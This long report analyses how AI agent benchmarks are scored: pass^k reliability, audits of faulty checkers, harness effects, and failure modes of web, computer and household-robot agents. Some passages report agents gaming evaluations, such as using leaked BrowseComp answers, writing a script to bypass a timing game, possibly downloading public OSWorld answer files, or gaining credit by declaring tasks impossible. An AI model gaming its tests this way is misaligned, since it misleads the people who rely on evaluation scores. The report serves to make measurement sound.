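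pass^k = (p_1^k + … + p_N^k) / N

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and over eight independent tries it is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task on each try would complete it all eight times only 43% of the time. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on an average try, and its pass^8, the share of tasks completed on all eight tries, was below 25% on the shop tasks.

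A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in k tries. For the same agent and eight tries, it is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%. This measure suits work where someone can discard the bad attempts, such as writing code that must pass tests. It is misleading for refunds, because the shop can't issue several and then choose the correct one.

The figure of 43% depends on every task having the same chance of success. If the agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Results from real agents can fall anywhere between these cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for three tries at each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use office, shopping and data-analysis software. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of single tries. If that had been its chance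 on every task, it should have completed about 47% of the tasks all three times. Instead, it completed 73.1% every time and failed 18.5% every time, so its results varied on only nine tasks.

Most of that agent's failures were predictable, so a company could find out which requests it can't handle and send them to a person, but trying them again would seldom help. Other models' results varied more from one try to the next. Claude Opus 5 had a higher single-try score than Fable 5.1, at 80.6%, but both models succeeded in all three tries on the same share of tasks, so the two measures rank them differently. Fable 5.1 ran with its safety filters on and Opus 5 without them, which may account for part of the difference.

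### Successful runs scored as failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited checkers from five benchmarks by examining 150 public runs scored as failures to see whether the agent had really failed. Fifty-seven runs came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from a 2025 collection of web-agent runs. The web runs covered four benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, its visual counterpart; WorkArena, which tests office work in the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which asks questions whose answers are on the open web.

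Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed the record of every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. For the remaining 46 runs, the researchers relied on the models' shared judgment.

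A review of the 150 verdicts found that 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible or something in the environment had blocked it. Another five runs had too little evidence to judge.

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Runs | Real failures | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
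|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address and page contents | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, against a reference answer | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

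The errors had different causes. WebArena's checkers rejected answers, such as the book recommendations, because the wording didn't match. OSWorld's checkers missed solutions that their authors hadn't thought of. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench used the live web, where an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in the sample, perhaps because business records have well-defined fields with few correct ways to fill them in.

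With 23 to 57 runs per benchmark, these rates are too uncertain to rank the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and it doesn't account for disagreement between reviewers. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, and one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong. The audit shows that wrong verdicts are common enough to matter, but it doesn't give a precise rate.

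The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all runs. If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld and 14% of its failures are really successes, as in the audit, its true success rate is about 66%. Wrong verdicts could make up a larger share of a stronger agent's failures. If the checkers for five tasks in a hundred reject good work, they account for one in eight failures for an agent that scores 60%, but half the failures for one that scores 90%. The web runs in the audit came from agents of 2025 or earlier, so the share of failures that are really successes may well be higher for the best current agents.

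### What went wrong in the real failures

That left 122 runs in which the agent had really failed. For each, the reviewers looked for the earliest error that caused the failure.

| Earliest decisive error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had no effect, without noticing | 36 | 29.5% |
| Going round in circles without finding another plan | 20 | 16.4% |
| Breaking a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8% |
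| Grounding: wrong place or wrong control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Invalid tool command, or an action the agent had no means to perform | 6 | 4.9% |
| Planning around a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Not checking the result, or checking it wrongly | 4 | 3.3% |
| Losing information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Some other error | 6 | 4.9% |
| No agreed category | 8 | 6.6% |

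The most common error was continuing after an action had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues group such runs with early stopping and poor checking as failures of verification and feedback. These make up 39.3% of the total, and planning errors make up 35.2%. Errors in carrying out a sensible plan make up only 13.9%, although grounding was one of the main problems when Xie and colleagues tested agents in 2024.

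These diagnoses are less certain than the verdicts. The two models' agreement had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a run had really failed, but only 0.41 on why. The two most common categories are also hard to tell apart, because both can look like an agent pressing the same button again and again. This counts as a planning error if the agent can't produce another approach, and as a feedback error if it has a good plan but fails to detect that the click had no effect.

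This kind of review depends heavily on screenshots. When the researchers removed them, GPT-5.5 found eight cases where the checker had rejected valid work, down from 14, and Claude found six, down from ten. A developer who keeps only a text log of an agent's actions would therefore miss many of the checker's mistakes.

### Failed runs scored as successes

The audit covered only runs scored as failures, so it could not find runs that passed when they should have failed. Dong and colleagues leave the study of false passes to later work. Because false passes raise scores and false failures lower them, we cannot tell whether a typical score is too high or too low without measuring the rates of both.

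Some false passes result from how a task is set up, as with the zoom task and tasks where the right response is to make no changes. If a customer asks for a change that the airline doesn't allow, the database should end up the same as it started, so an agent that crashed on its first step would pass a check of the database alone. Checking whether the customer got an explanation would require reading the messages. About 8% of the OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to report this. An agent that declared every task impossible would get credit for those tasks without trying anything.

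Agents can also pass a test by finding leaked answers instead of solving the problems. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can track down obscure facts on the web, and some of its answers have leaked onto web pages. In 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system flagged solutions that the original one had missed. In the single-agent tests, Anthropic reclassified three passes as failures, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent tests, it found 11 suspect passes, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

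The corrections barely changed these scores, but they cover only cases that an earlier filter missed, and Anthropic was looking for one particular kind of unintended solution. The corrections don't show how often a checker passes work that is simply wrong. Epoch AI pointed out a similar weakness in OSWorld, where the files showing each task's finished state are public, so an agent with internet access could download them. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done so.

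Stricter checkers reduce false passes but can reject more valid work. In an airline test similar to τ-bench, the agent was expected to refuse to change a basic economy booking, because the airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic developed the model, so it isn't a neutral judge. A checker that requires an unchanged booking would fail this solution, and whether that verdict is wrong depends on whether the airline meant to allow the workaround. Dong and colleagues recommend that checkers test exactly what the task states, but that helps only if the people who wrote the rules had considered such a case.

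### How the harness changes the score

Even when every verdict is correct, changing only the step limit can greatly change a model's score. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But more steps don't always help. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100.

The software around the model, called the harness, matters about as much. With 100 steps and one attempt per task, agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 range from 66.0% to 76.3% on the official list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its own official run and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a product that also lets the model run code. Some harnesses try a task several times and choose one of the attempts, which a buyer who sees only the score might not realize. With ten attempts per task, Agent S3 with GPT-5 rose from 62.6% to 69.9%.

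Faults in a harness can be mistaken for weaknesses in a model. Anthropic found a bug in the tool that let its models zoom in on part of the screen, and it raised the amount of text a model could produce per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After retesting Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance. Steel.dev records an increase from 79.6% to 85.4%. The newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on the corrected harness, so comparing it with Preview's old score would have shown an improvement of more than five points when there was none.

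Testers also have to decide how to score runs that never properly started. On the public Toolathlon leaderboard, 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 attempts produced no record of any action, and Toolathlon counted them as failures. The model scored 76.2% there and 79.9% in Anthropic's own tests, a gap Anthropic attributes to these empty runs. Leaving them out gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but a customer whose agent never started would still count the run as a failure.

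## What mistakes do web and computer agents make?

Researchers have to go through agents' runs step by step to learn why they fail. Two studies did this with very different agents. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested small, cheap models on short tasks on live websites and concluded that the agents mostly failed at carrying out their plans. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested stronger models on office work that usually takes a person more than an hour and concluded that the agents could click and write code well enough but lost track of the task.

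### Six places where errors arise

The table sorts errors by the part of the agent's work in which they arise. The examples come from the two studies.

| Where the error arises | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the page or screen | The agent misidentifies something in front of it, or gets its position wrong | An agent that should have filtered for the safety department clicked a "Safety" button, which opened a page about the company's safety practices |
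| Understanding the instruction | The agent aims for a different result from the one the user wants | Instead of just entering the approved purchases in an order form, an agent wrote a status log that included the rejected ones |
| Planning | The agent chooses steps that can't reach the goal, or that rely on something it hasn't checked | A plan for finding a winter coat on clearance assumed that the shop's website had a clearance filter |
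| Executing | The next step makes sense, but the agent's action doesn't achieve it | An agent tried three times to choose a theme park from a menu, and failed each time |
| Keeping track of constraints | The agent forgets a condition that the result must meet, or doesn't update it | An agent filling in purchase orders missed an approval that arrived late |
| Deciding that the task is done | The agent stops without evidence that the result is right | An agent entered a ZIP code and assumed it had succeeded, without checking the search result |

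One run can contain several of these errors. In the theme-park run, the agent, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, had to find deals for the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. It searched Google and opened the deals page of a different park, Great Adventure. It then went to a page for all the parks and tried to select "Great Escape Park" from a menu. When this failed, it opened the menu and tried the same selection two more times. A reviewer looking for the first mistake might choose opening the wrong park's page, while one looking for the obstacle that ended the run would choose the failed menu selection. A third might say that the real error was repeating the selection after it had failed.

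### Separating the plan from its execution

Aghzal and colleagues divided an agent's work into three layers. High-level planning produces a short list of subgoals, low-level execution turns each subgoal into clicks and typing, and replanning revises the list when a subgoal fails. To separate high-level planning from execution, they gave the agent a plan based on human annotations. If the agent still failed, its own high-level planning couldn't be the cause.

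The researchers used 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark on live websites. Experts had marked the key points that a successful run should reach, and the researchers turned these into plans of about three subgoals each. The plan for the theme-park task was to open the Great Escape page and then go to its ticket store. The agents saw each page as structured text, without a screenshot.

Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. The models' own plans were passable. When GPT-5 nano wrote its plans in ordinary language, they left out only 4.2% of the human steps, although 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. Having it write plans in PDDL, a formal planning language that states what must be true before each action and what the action changes, reduced the unmatched steps to 15.4%. The agent did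 almost as well with these plans as with the human ones. Since a better plan made so little difference, Aghzal and colleagues called execution the main bottleneck.

In the logs, 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 16.7% took place outside the website it was supposed to use. When it jumped directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. When it had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its commands were invalid, compared with 2% when it could only pick from a numbered list of available actions. But when it was uncertain, it tended to pick an arbitrary action from the list, so more of its commands were valid but not necessarily more useful.

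After a failure, the agent got one chance to revise its plan and could either continue from the last subgoal it had achieved or start again. Revising the plan raised GPT-5 nano's success rate substantially but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans resembled the human plans less than the first plans did, but the agent achieved more of the subgoals in them, probably because it had already seen how the site worked.

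That result makes it less clear that execution is to blame. A plan that suits a person may not suit an agent that can't operate a certain menu, so the human plans may have contributed to some failures. The researchers also didn't test how well people could carry out the model's plans. Their experiment shows that execution errors alone were enough to make most tasks fail, but not how many tasks would have failed because of bad plans. The success rates are approximate because GPT-5 nano also served as the judge. The researchers checked 50 of its final verdicts by hand and agreed with 43.

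### Office work that changes along the way

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. The tasks include visa forms, expense claims, video editing and engineering models, and most involve more than one program or website. XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so it could control what they contained and inspect them afterwards.

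In one task, an accountant asks the agent to prepare the month's purchase orders. The manager has posted the rules in a chat channel, including budget limits and approved vendors. While the agent is working, the manager sends a message allowing an exception for a camera that the marketing team wants, and a later one that raises the hardware budget limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The agent has to notice these messages, work out which entries are now wrong, and correct them. If it reads the rules only once, its form will follow the old ones. Ten of the 108 tasks change like this while the agent is working.

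Six tasks require the agent to ask the user something, and a task can belong to both groups. The simulated user answers only from facts the testers supplied. In a visa task, the applicant needs to show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate on the desktop shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the gap and asked for a new certificate. When one arrived, it questioned that too, because the account number and dates were the same as on the old one.

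Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, such as whether a form contains the right amount. As in the original OSWorld, only the final state is scored. Most checks are ordinary programs, but a language model decides 11.5% of the total score, for questions such as whether an email suits its context. Before release, two people worked through every task, and the testers ran strong agents on it to look for loopholes and valid solutions that the checkers rejected.

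In XLANG Lab's own tests, published in June 2026, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting and could make several tool calls per step. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, had a partial score of 54.8%, and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% in full, had a partial score of 49.5%, and cost about $25 per task. On the original OSWorld, the strongest models in the study completed roughly 80% of the tasks.

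The agents completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. On the 17 longest, which would take a person at least 163 minutes, neither completed any. But some tasks that are quick for a person were also hard for the agents. In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can follow it and close it. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved.

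More steps helped some models much more than others. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5's rose from 46.7% to 49.5% and then stopped improving, so its remaining failures were not due to a lack of steps.

### How the long runs failed

XLANG Lab concluded that the agents' main problems were dropping conditions that the user had stated, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and submitting work without checking it. Basic skills such as clicking or writing code were not, in its view, the main problem.

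For example, one agent had to file an expense claim for a user who had attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford. It had to read the university's or employer's travel policy, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges, take an employee number from an old claim and fill in a long form. It did all this and submitted the claim in 493 steps. But it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments, so it received a partial score of 0.76 and the task counted as unfinished.

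To see how common such problems were, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 108 runs by each of four models, and people then verified the labels. A run could have several labels. The table gives the results for the two strongest models.

| Label | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The result was plausible but wrong in some required detail | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| The agent stopped too early or checked too little | 83.3% | 79.6% |
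| The agent kept retrying or changing approach without getting closer | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| The agent drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| The agent misread the screen or couldn't use it reliably | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| The environment or checker may have been partly at fault | 42.6% | 39.8% |

These counts support the point about checking, but they also show that agents still had trouble reading screens. Opus 4.7 had this trouble in almost half of its runs. GPT-5.5 had it less often, perhaps because it relied mainly on code, files or other programmatic access in 71% of the tasks and so spent less time on the screen. Working this way sometimes caused other errors. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

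The last row of the table is a reason to treat some of the failures with caution. In the visa task, for example, Opus 4.7 lost points at the end because of a formatting problem in the checker. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own runs, although people checked the labels.

XLANG Lab also measured how the agents divided their effort. They spent about 42% of it on the three most common activities, which were finding things on the screen, working out how the tools behaved and extracting information. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from errors and repairing them. Routine checks of the work, counted separately, took about 10%. The researchers see error recovery as an obvious place to improve. But an agent first has to notice the right error, and more repair isn't always a good sign. MiniMax M3, one of the weakest models, spent the largest share of its effort on repair.

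The researchers claim more broadly that agents are weakest when they must work out or keep track of information that nobody has stated in one place. The scores alone don't show this clearly. Opus 4.7's partial scores on the four relevant kinds of task ranged from 45% to 53%, close to its overall 49%. It scored lowest on tasks with a constantly changing screen (36%), tutorials to follow (43%), and precise visual work or media editing (44% each). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished three of the ten tasks with new messages (30%), more than twice their overall completion rate.

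XLANG Lab warns against relying on these raw scores, because an agent can fail before it reaches the difficult part or find a way round it. In a browser game meant to test its timing, GPT-5.5 got a passing score by writing a script that watched the game and pressed the keys. The researchers reviewed individual runs to see whether each agent had reached the intended difficulty and failed because of it. These reviews are better evidence than the raw scores, but they depend on the reviewers' judgement about causes. Also, only ten tasks had messages that arrived partway through.

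### Where the scores stand now

Scores have risen quickly since June. Steel listed these results in late November 2026, with a limit of 500 steps wherever the testers stated one.

| Model or agent | Who ran the test | Partial score | Tasks finished in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
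| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% (offline tasks only) | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% (offline tasks only) | Not listed |
| Simular Sai | Simular AI | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% (modified tasks and grading) | 41.7% (modified tasks and grading) |

The best completion rate in the table is 41.7%, about twice the best in June, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Excluding that run, the best is Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0%. The test also changed in August, when XLANG Lab released a new version. Google and OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares models on that subset and gives 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing these scores is fairer than comparing rows of the table, though they are still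 partial scores.

Steel and Yutori rank agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks finished in full, so the two measures are easy to mix up. The same run by Opus 4.8 could appear as 54.8% on one site and 20.6% on another. The order of agents can also change, since Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks.

Steel has no OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Snorkel AI reports pass rates of 47.5% and 46.9% for them on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. That test relies less on graphical programs, so we can't infer the two models' OSWorld 2.0 scores from it.

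### Why a high partial score can mean few finished tasks

An agent can pass nearly every checkpoint and still leave many tasks unfinished. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and the agent has a 98% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its partial score will average 98%, but its chance of passing them all is

0.98^27 ≈ 0.58

So it would finish only 58% of its tasks.

The real results don't fit this simple model. If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently with a chance of 54.8%, its chance of finishing a task would have been

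0.548^27 ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in eleven million. It actually finished about one in five. To finish that many with independent checkpoints, it would have needed to pass about 94% of them.

The explanation is that successes cluster by task. Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint in some tasks and far fewer in others. The finished tasks account for 20.6 points of its partial score, which leaves 34.2 points for the other 79.4% of the tasks:

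34.2 / 79.4 ≈ 0.43

On the tasks it didn't finish, it therefore earned an average of about 43% of the credit.

The clustering likely occurs because some tasks are easier than others and because the checkpoints within a task depend on each other. For example, an agent that misses the message about the new hardware vendor may get several rows of the form wrong. The two scores can't show which reason matters more. Finding out whether Opus 4.8 would finish the same tasks again would require repeated runs.

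The same calculation with Snorkel AI's figures gives about 54% for Opus 5 on its unfinished tasks. Newer agents therefore seem to finish more tasks and get further on the ones they don't finish, though the versions of the test may differ.

### Is planning or execution the bigger problem?

The two studies seem to disagree. Aghzal and colleagues blame execution, while XLANG Lab mostly blames failures to keep track of the task and check the result. The studies used different agents, tasks and definitions, each of which could explain part of the disagreement.

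The web study used small models from 2025, and stronger models may make fewer basic errors. OpenAI's results on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place in a screenshot, support this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%. But stronger models also plan better. XLANG Lab's labels show that MiniMax M3 misread the screen or had trouble using it in 61% of its runs and lost the goal or a constraint in 81%. Both rates were lower for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but the larger drop from M3 was in screen problems for GPT-5.5 and in planning problems for Opus 4.7. So it isn't clear that execution errors disappear before planning errors as models improve.

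Task length probably explains more. The web tasks took an average of seven actions with the human plans, so an agent had few chances to forget a constraint. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has many more. But length can't explain why small models failed most of the short web tasks.

The two groups also meant different things by "execution". Aghzal and colleagues counted everything below the list of subgoals, including the choice to search Google and the failure to notice that an action had changed nothing. XLANG Lab used the term more narrowly, mainly for clicking and writing code, and treated a failure to check the result as a separate problem. XLANG Lab could have counted the repeated attempts to use the theme-park menu in Dong and colleagues' audit as a planning error or a failure to use feedback, but probably not as an execution error.

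*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, sorts the failures in about 10,000 runs by seven models into three groups: errors in plans and actions, failures to monitor progress, and failures to judge the outcome. Because the first group combines planning with action, its total can't show which is the bigger problem.

Much of the conflict disappears if failures to notice and use feedback are counted separately. A third of GPT-5 nano's actions on the websites changed nothing, and it often repeated actions that had failed. In OSWorld 2.0, agents submitted forms without checking them and kept following rules that the manager had changed. In both studies, agents often had the information they needed to correct themselves and didn't use it. The two studies had no models or tasks in common, so it is still unknown how much of the remaining difference comes from the models and how much from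 the length of the tasks.

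## What goes wrong when the agent has a body?

An embodied agent can make the same errors in reading, planning and checking as a web agent, and its movements can also fail. A web agent's mouse pointer goes exactly where the agent sends it, but a robot's hand may miss an object, push it away or drop it.

### Planning and moving

In advanced household robots, a language model usually chooses the subgoals and a second system moves the body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the second system as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands such as joint angles and gripper positions. Ordinary control software can also move the body.

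Suppose the shopper from the earlier example has such a robot and asks it to pack the size 42 shoes for the courier. The table shows what each part could get wrong. Its error types come from *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,092 questions for models that might direct a robot.

| Part at fault | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Wrong object | The robot packs the 41s |
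| Language model | Missing step | It never closes the box |
| Language model | Wrong order | It closes the box before the second shoe is in |
| Movement controller | Misaligned position | The gripper closes beside the shoe |
| Movement controller | Wrong path | The arm knocks the box over |
| Movement controller | Early release | The shoe falls before it is over the box |

Some failures arise between the two parts. The controller might pick up a shoe but grip it in a way that makes it impossible to fit into the box. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which finishing one skill didn't always leave the robot ready for the next.

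Luo and colleagues took RoboBench's execution errors from recordings of real robots. Real planning errors were scarce, so the team created some by altering correct plans. RoboBench therefore tests whether a model can recognize a planning error, but it doesn't measure how often robots make one.

The models also have to write plans. A judge model compares each plan with a human-annotated one and estimates how far it would get in the pictured scene. Each part earns up to 10 points, and

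plan score = (step score + completion score) / 20

A plan with four of the five required steps gets 8 points for its steps. If the missing step is opening the box, the shoes can't go in, so the completion score might be only 2, which gives a plan score of 0.5. The 18 models in the study had trouble with long plans, diagnosing failures and indirect requests, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of a request for a drink. Luo and colleagues also found that a model's scores on perception and on choosing where to grasp were good predictors of how well a VLA built on it would handle objects, so the two parts of a robot depend on some of the same abilities.

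### Answering and acting in the same home

Unlike a chatbot, a robot has a body and acts in steps. *SMH-Bench* (2026) helps separate these two differences by comparing answering with acting in homes where the agent has no body. Its 1,100 tasks involve simulated lights, air conditioners, locks and other devices, up to 135 in one home. One request is to turn on the fans and air conditioners in every humid room except the hallway.

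Each model worked in two settings. In the direct setting, it received a summary of the whole home and wrote its complete answer at once. In the interactive setting, it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices, then used tools to look up the rest and operate the devices. In both settings, the checker for control tasks ran the model's commands and inspected the final state of the home. A run failed if it changed an unrelated device.

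| Model | All tasks: direct | All tasks: interactive | Ambiguous requests: direct | Ambiguous requests: interactive | Automations: direct | Automations: interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 85.2% | 72.7% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 84.1% | 61.3% | 91.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 65.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5% | 75.5% | 65.3% | 85.3% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
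| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2% | 64.3% | 47.3% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the 13 models scored higher on average when they could act step by step. The gains were often largest on ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer, because the model could check the room's state before acting. Seven models did worse in the interactive setting on automations, which are rules such as "turn on the hall light when someone moves". The researchers attribute this to errors that build up over several steps, but they didn't test this separately, and the models also received different information in the two settings.

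The researchers also sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors. The most common in both settings were missing or malformed output fields. In the direct setting, the model also issued invalid commands and confused cases where it should act with cases where it should ask. In the interactive setting, it often made unnecessary tool calls. So acting removed some errors and introduced others, and most models did better overall. But a valid command to a simulated lamp always works, whereas a robot's attempt to pick something up can fail.

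### Chores with simplified movement

In ALFRED, a benchmark from 2020, agents carry out household instructions in simulated rooms. The agent moves around and uses commands such as "pick", "open" and "slice", and the simulator performs the hand movements. EmbodiedBench combines a version of ALFRED with three other environments, one of which tests how well agents handle objects with a robot arm.

Scores on EmbodiedBench depend heavily on how much of the movement the model has to control. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 62% of the ALFRED tasks but only 27% of the manipulation tasks. The researchers then gave eight models extra tools for perception, planning and control. Average success rose by 31 percentage points on ALFRED and 36 on navigation, but by only 7 on manipulation.

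*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ALFRED's commands for longer chores. Its 300 tasks, called LongAct, average nine goals each, such as putting a laptop on the bedroom desk, bringing a cup of coffee and turning on the lamp. People needed more than 500 steps per task. The agent had separate modules for planning, carrying out commands, remembering where things were, and checking the work. With GPT-5, it achieved 59% of the goals but completed only 16% of the tasks. People who controlled the simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse achieved 92.9% of the goals and completed 66.7% of the tasks.

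Zhu and colleagues examined 301 failed items from the checklists describing how each home should look at the end. A language model assigned each failure to a category.

| Cause | Share of failed items |
|---|---|
| Execution: not reaching the right position, or using the wrong manipulation command | 46.3% |
| Planning: wrong subgoals or wrong order | 27.7% |
| Perception and memory: not finding an object, or recalling the wrong one | 26.0% |

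Manipulation was the hardest part of execution, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that language-model agents struggle most with the most physical interactions. Their simulator weakens the support for this conclusion because a single command picks up an object, so the robot can't fumble it. In one run, the agent tried to slice bread that wasn't on a surface, which could also be called a planning error. A real robot would face the same problems and would also have to control how it grips and moves objects.

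The perception and memory errors are more surprising, because the simulator supplied the exact outline and distance of every visible object. But the agent still had to work out which of several similar objects the instruction referred to, and remember where it had seen that object.

### BEHAVIOR-1K and partial credit

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 household activities in a simulator that models much more of the physics. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation*, the simulator covers cloth, liquids, heating and cutting. The challenge is a yearly contest that uses some of these activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, and two arms with grippers. It sees through one camera on its head and one on each wrist.

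The contest ranks entries by Q-score, a partial score whose checkpoints are conditions that must hold at the end of the task:

Q = conditions met / all conditions

Suppose the task of packing the shoes had four conditions: the left shoe is in the box, the right shoe is in the box, the box is closed, and the box is on the hall table. If the right shoe slips out of the gripper and slides under the bed, but the robot does everything else, it gets 3/4 = 0.75. Over four runs with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, the average is

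(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.625

The robot completed only one run in four, and in two of the others the shopper would have returned a single shoe. If a task has several acceptable outcomes, such as the box being on either of two tables, the score is based on the one the robot came closest to.

A robot can get the same Q-score on two tasks while behaving differently on each. A system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) averaged 0.700 over ten runs of cooking a frozen pie and 0.700 over ten runs of tidying a bathroom. It completed the pie task seven times, so the other three runs must have scored zero. It completed the bathroom task twice, and the other eight runs averaged 0.625. The robot is therefore useful for cooking the pie, but someone would usually have to finish tidying the bathroom.

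### From 26% to 68% in a year

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 tasks. The winner, an independent team called the Robot Learning Collective, had a Q-score of 0.260, or about 26%, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. Four of the 18 entries scored zero. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) increased the number of tasks to 100, and its results came out in November.

| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Tasks finished in full |
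|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, first in 2025 | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star, first in 2026 | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001, second in 2026 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber, third in 2026 | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

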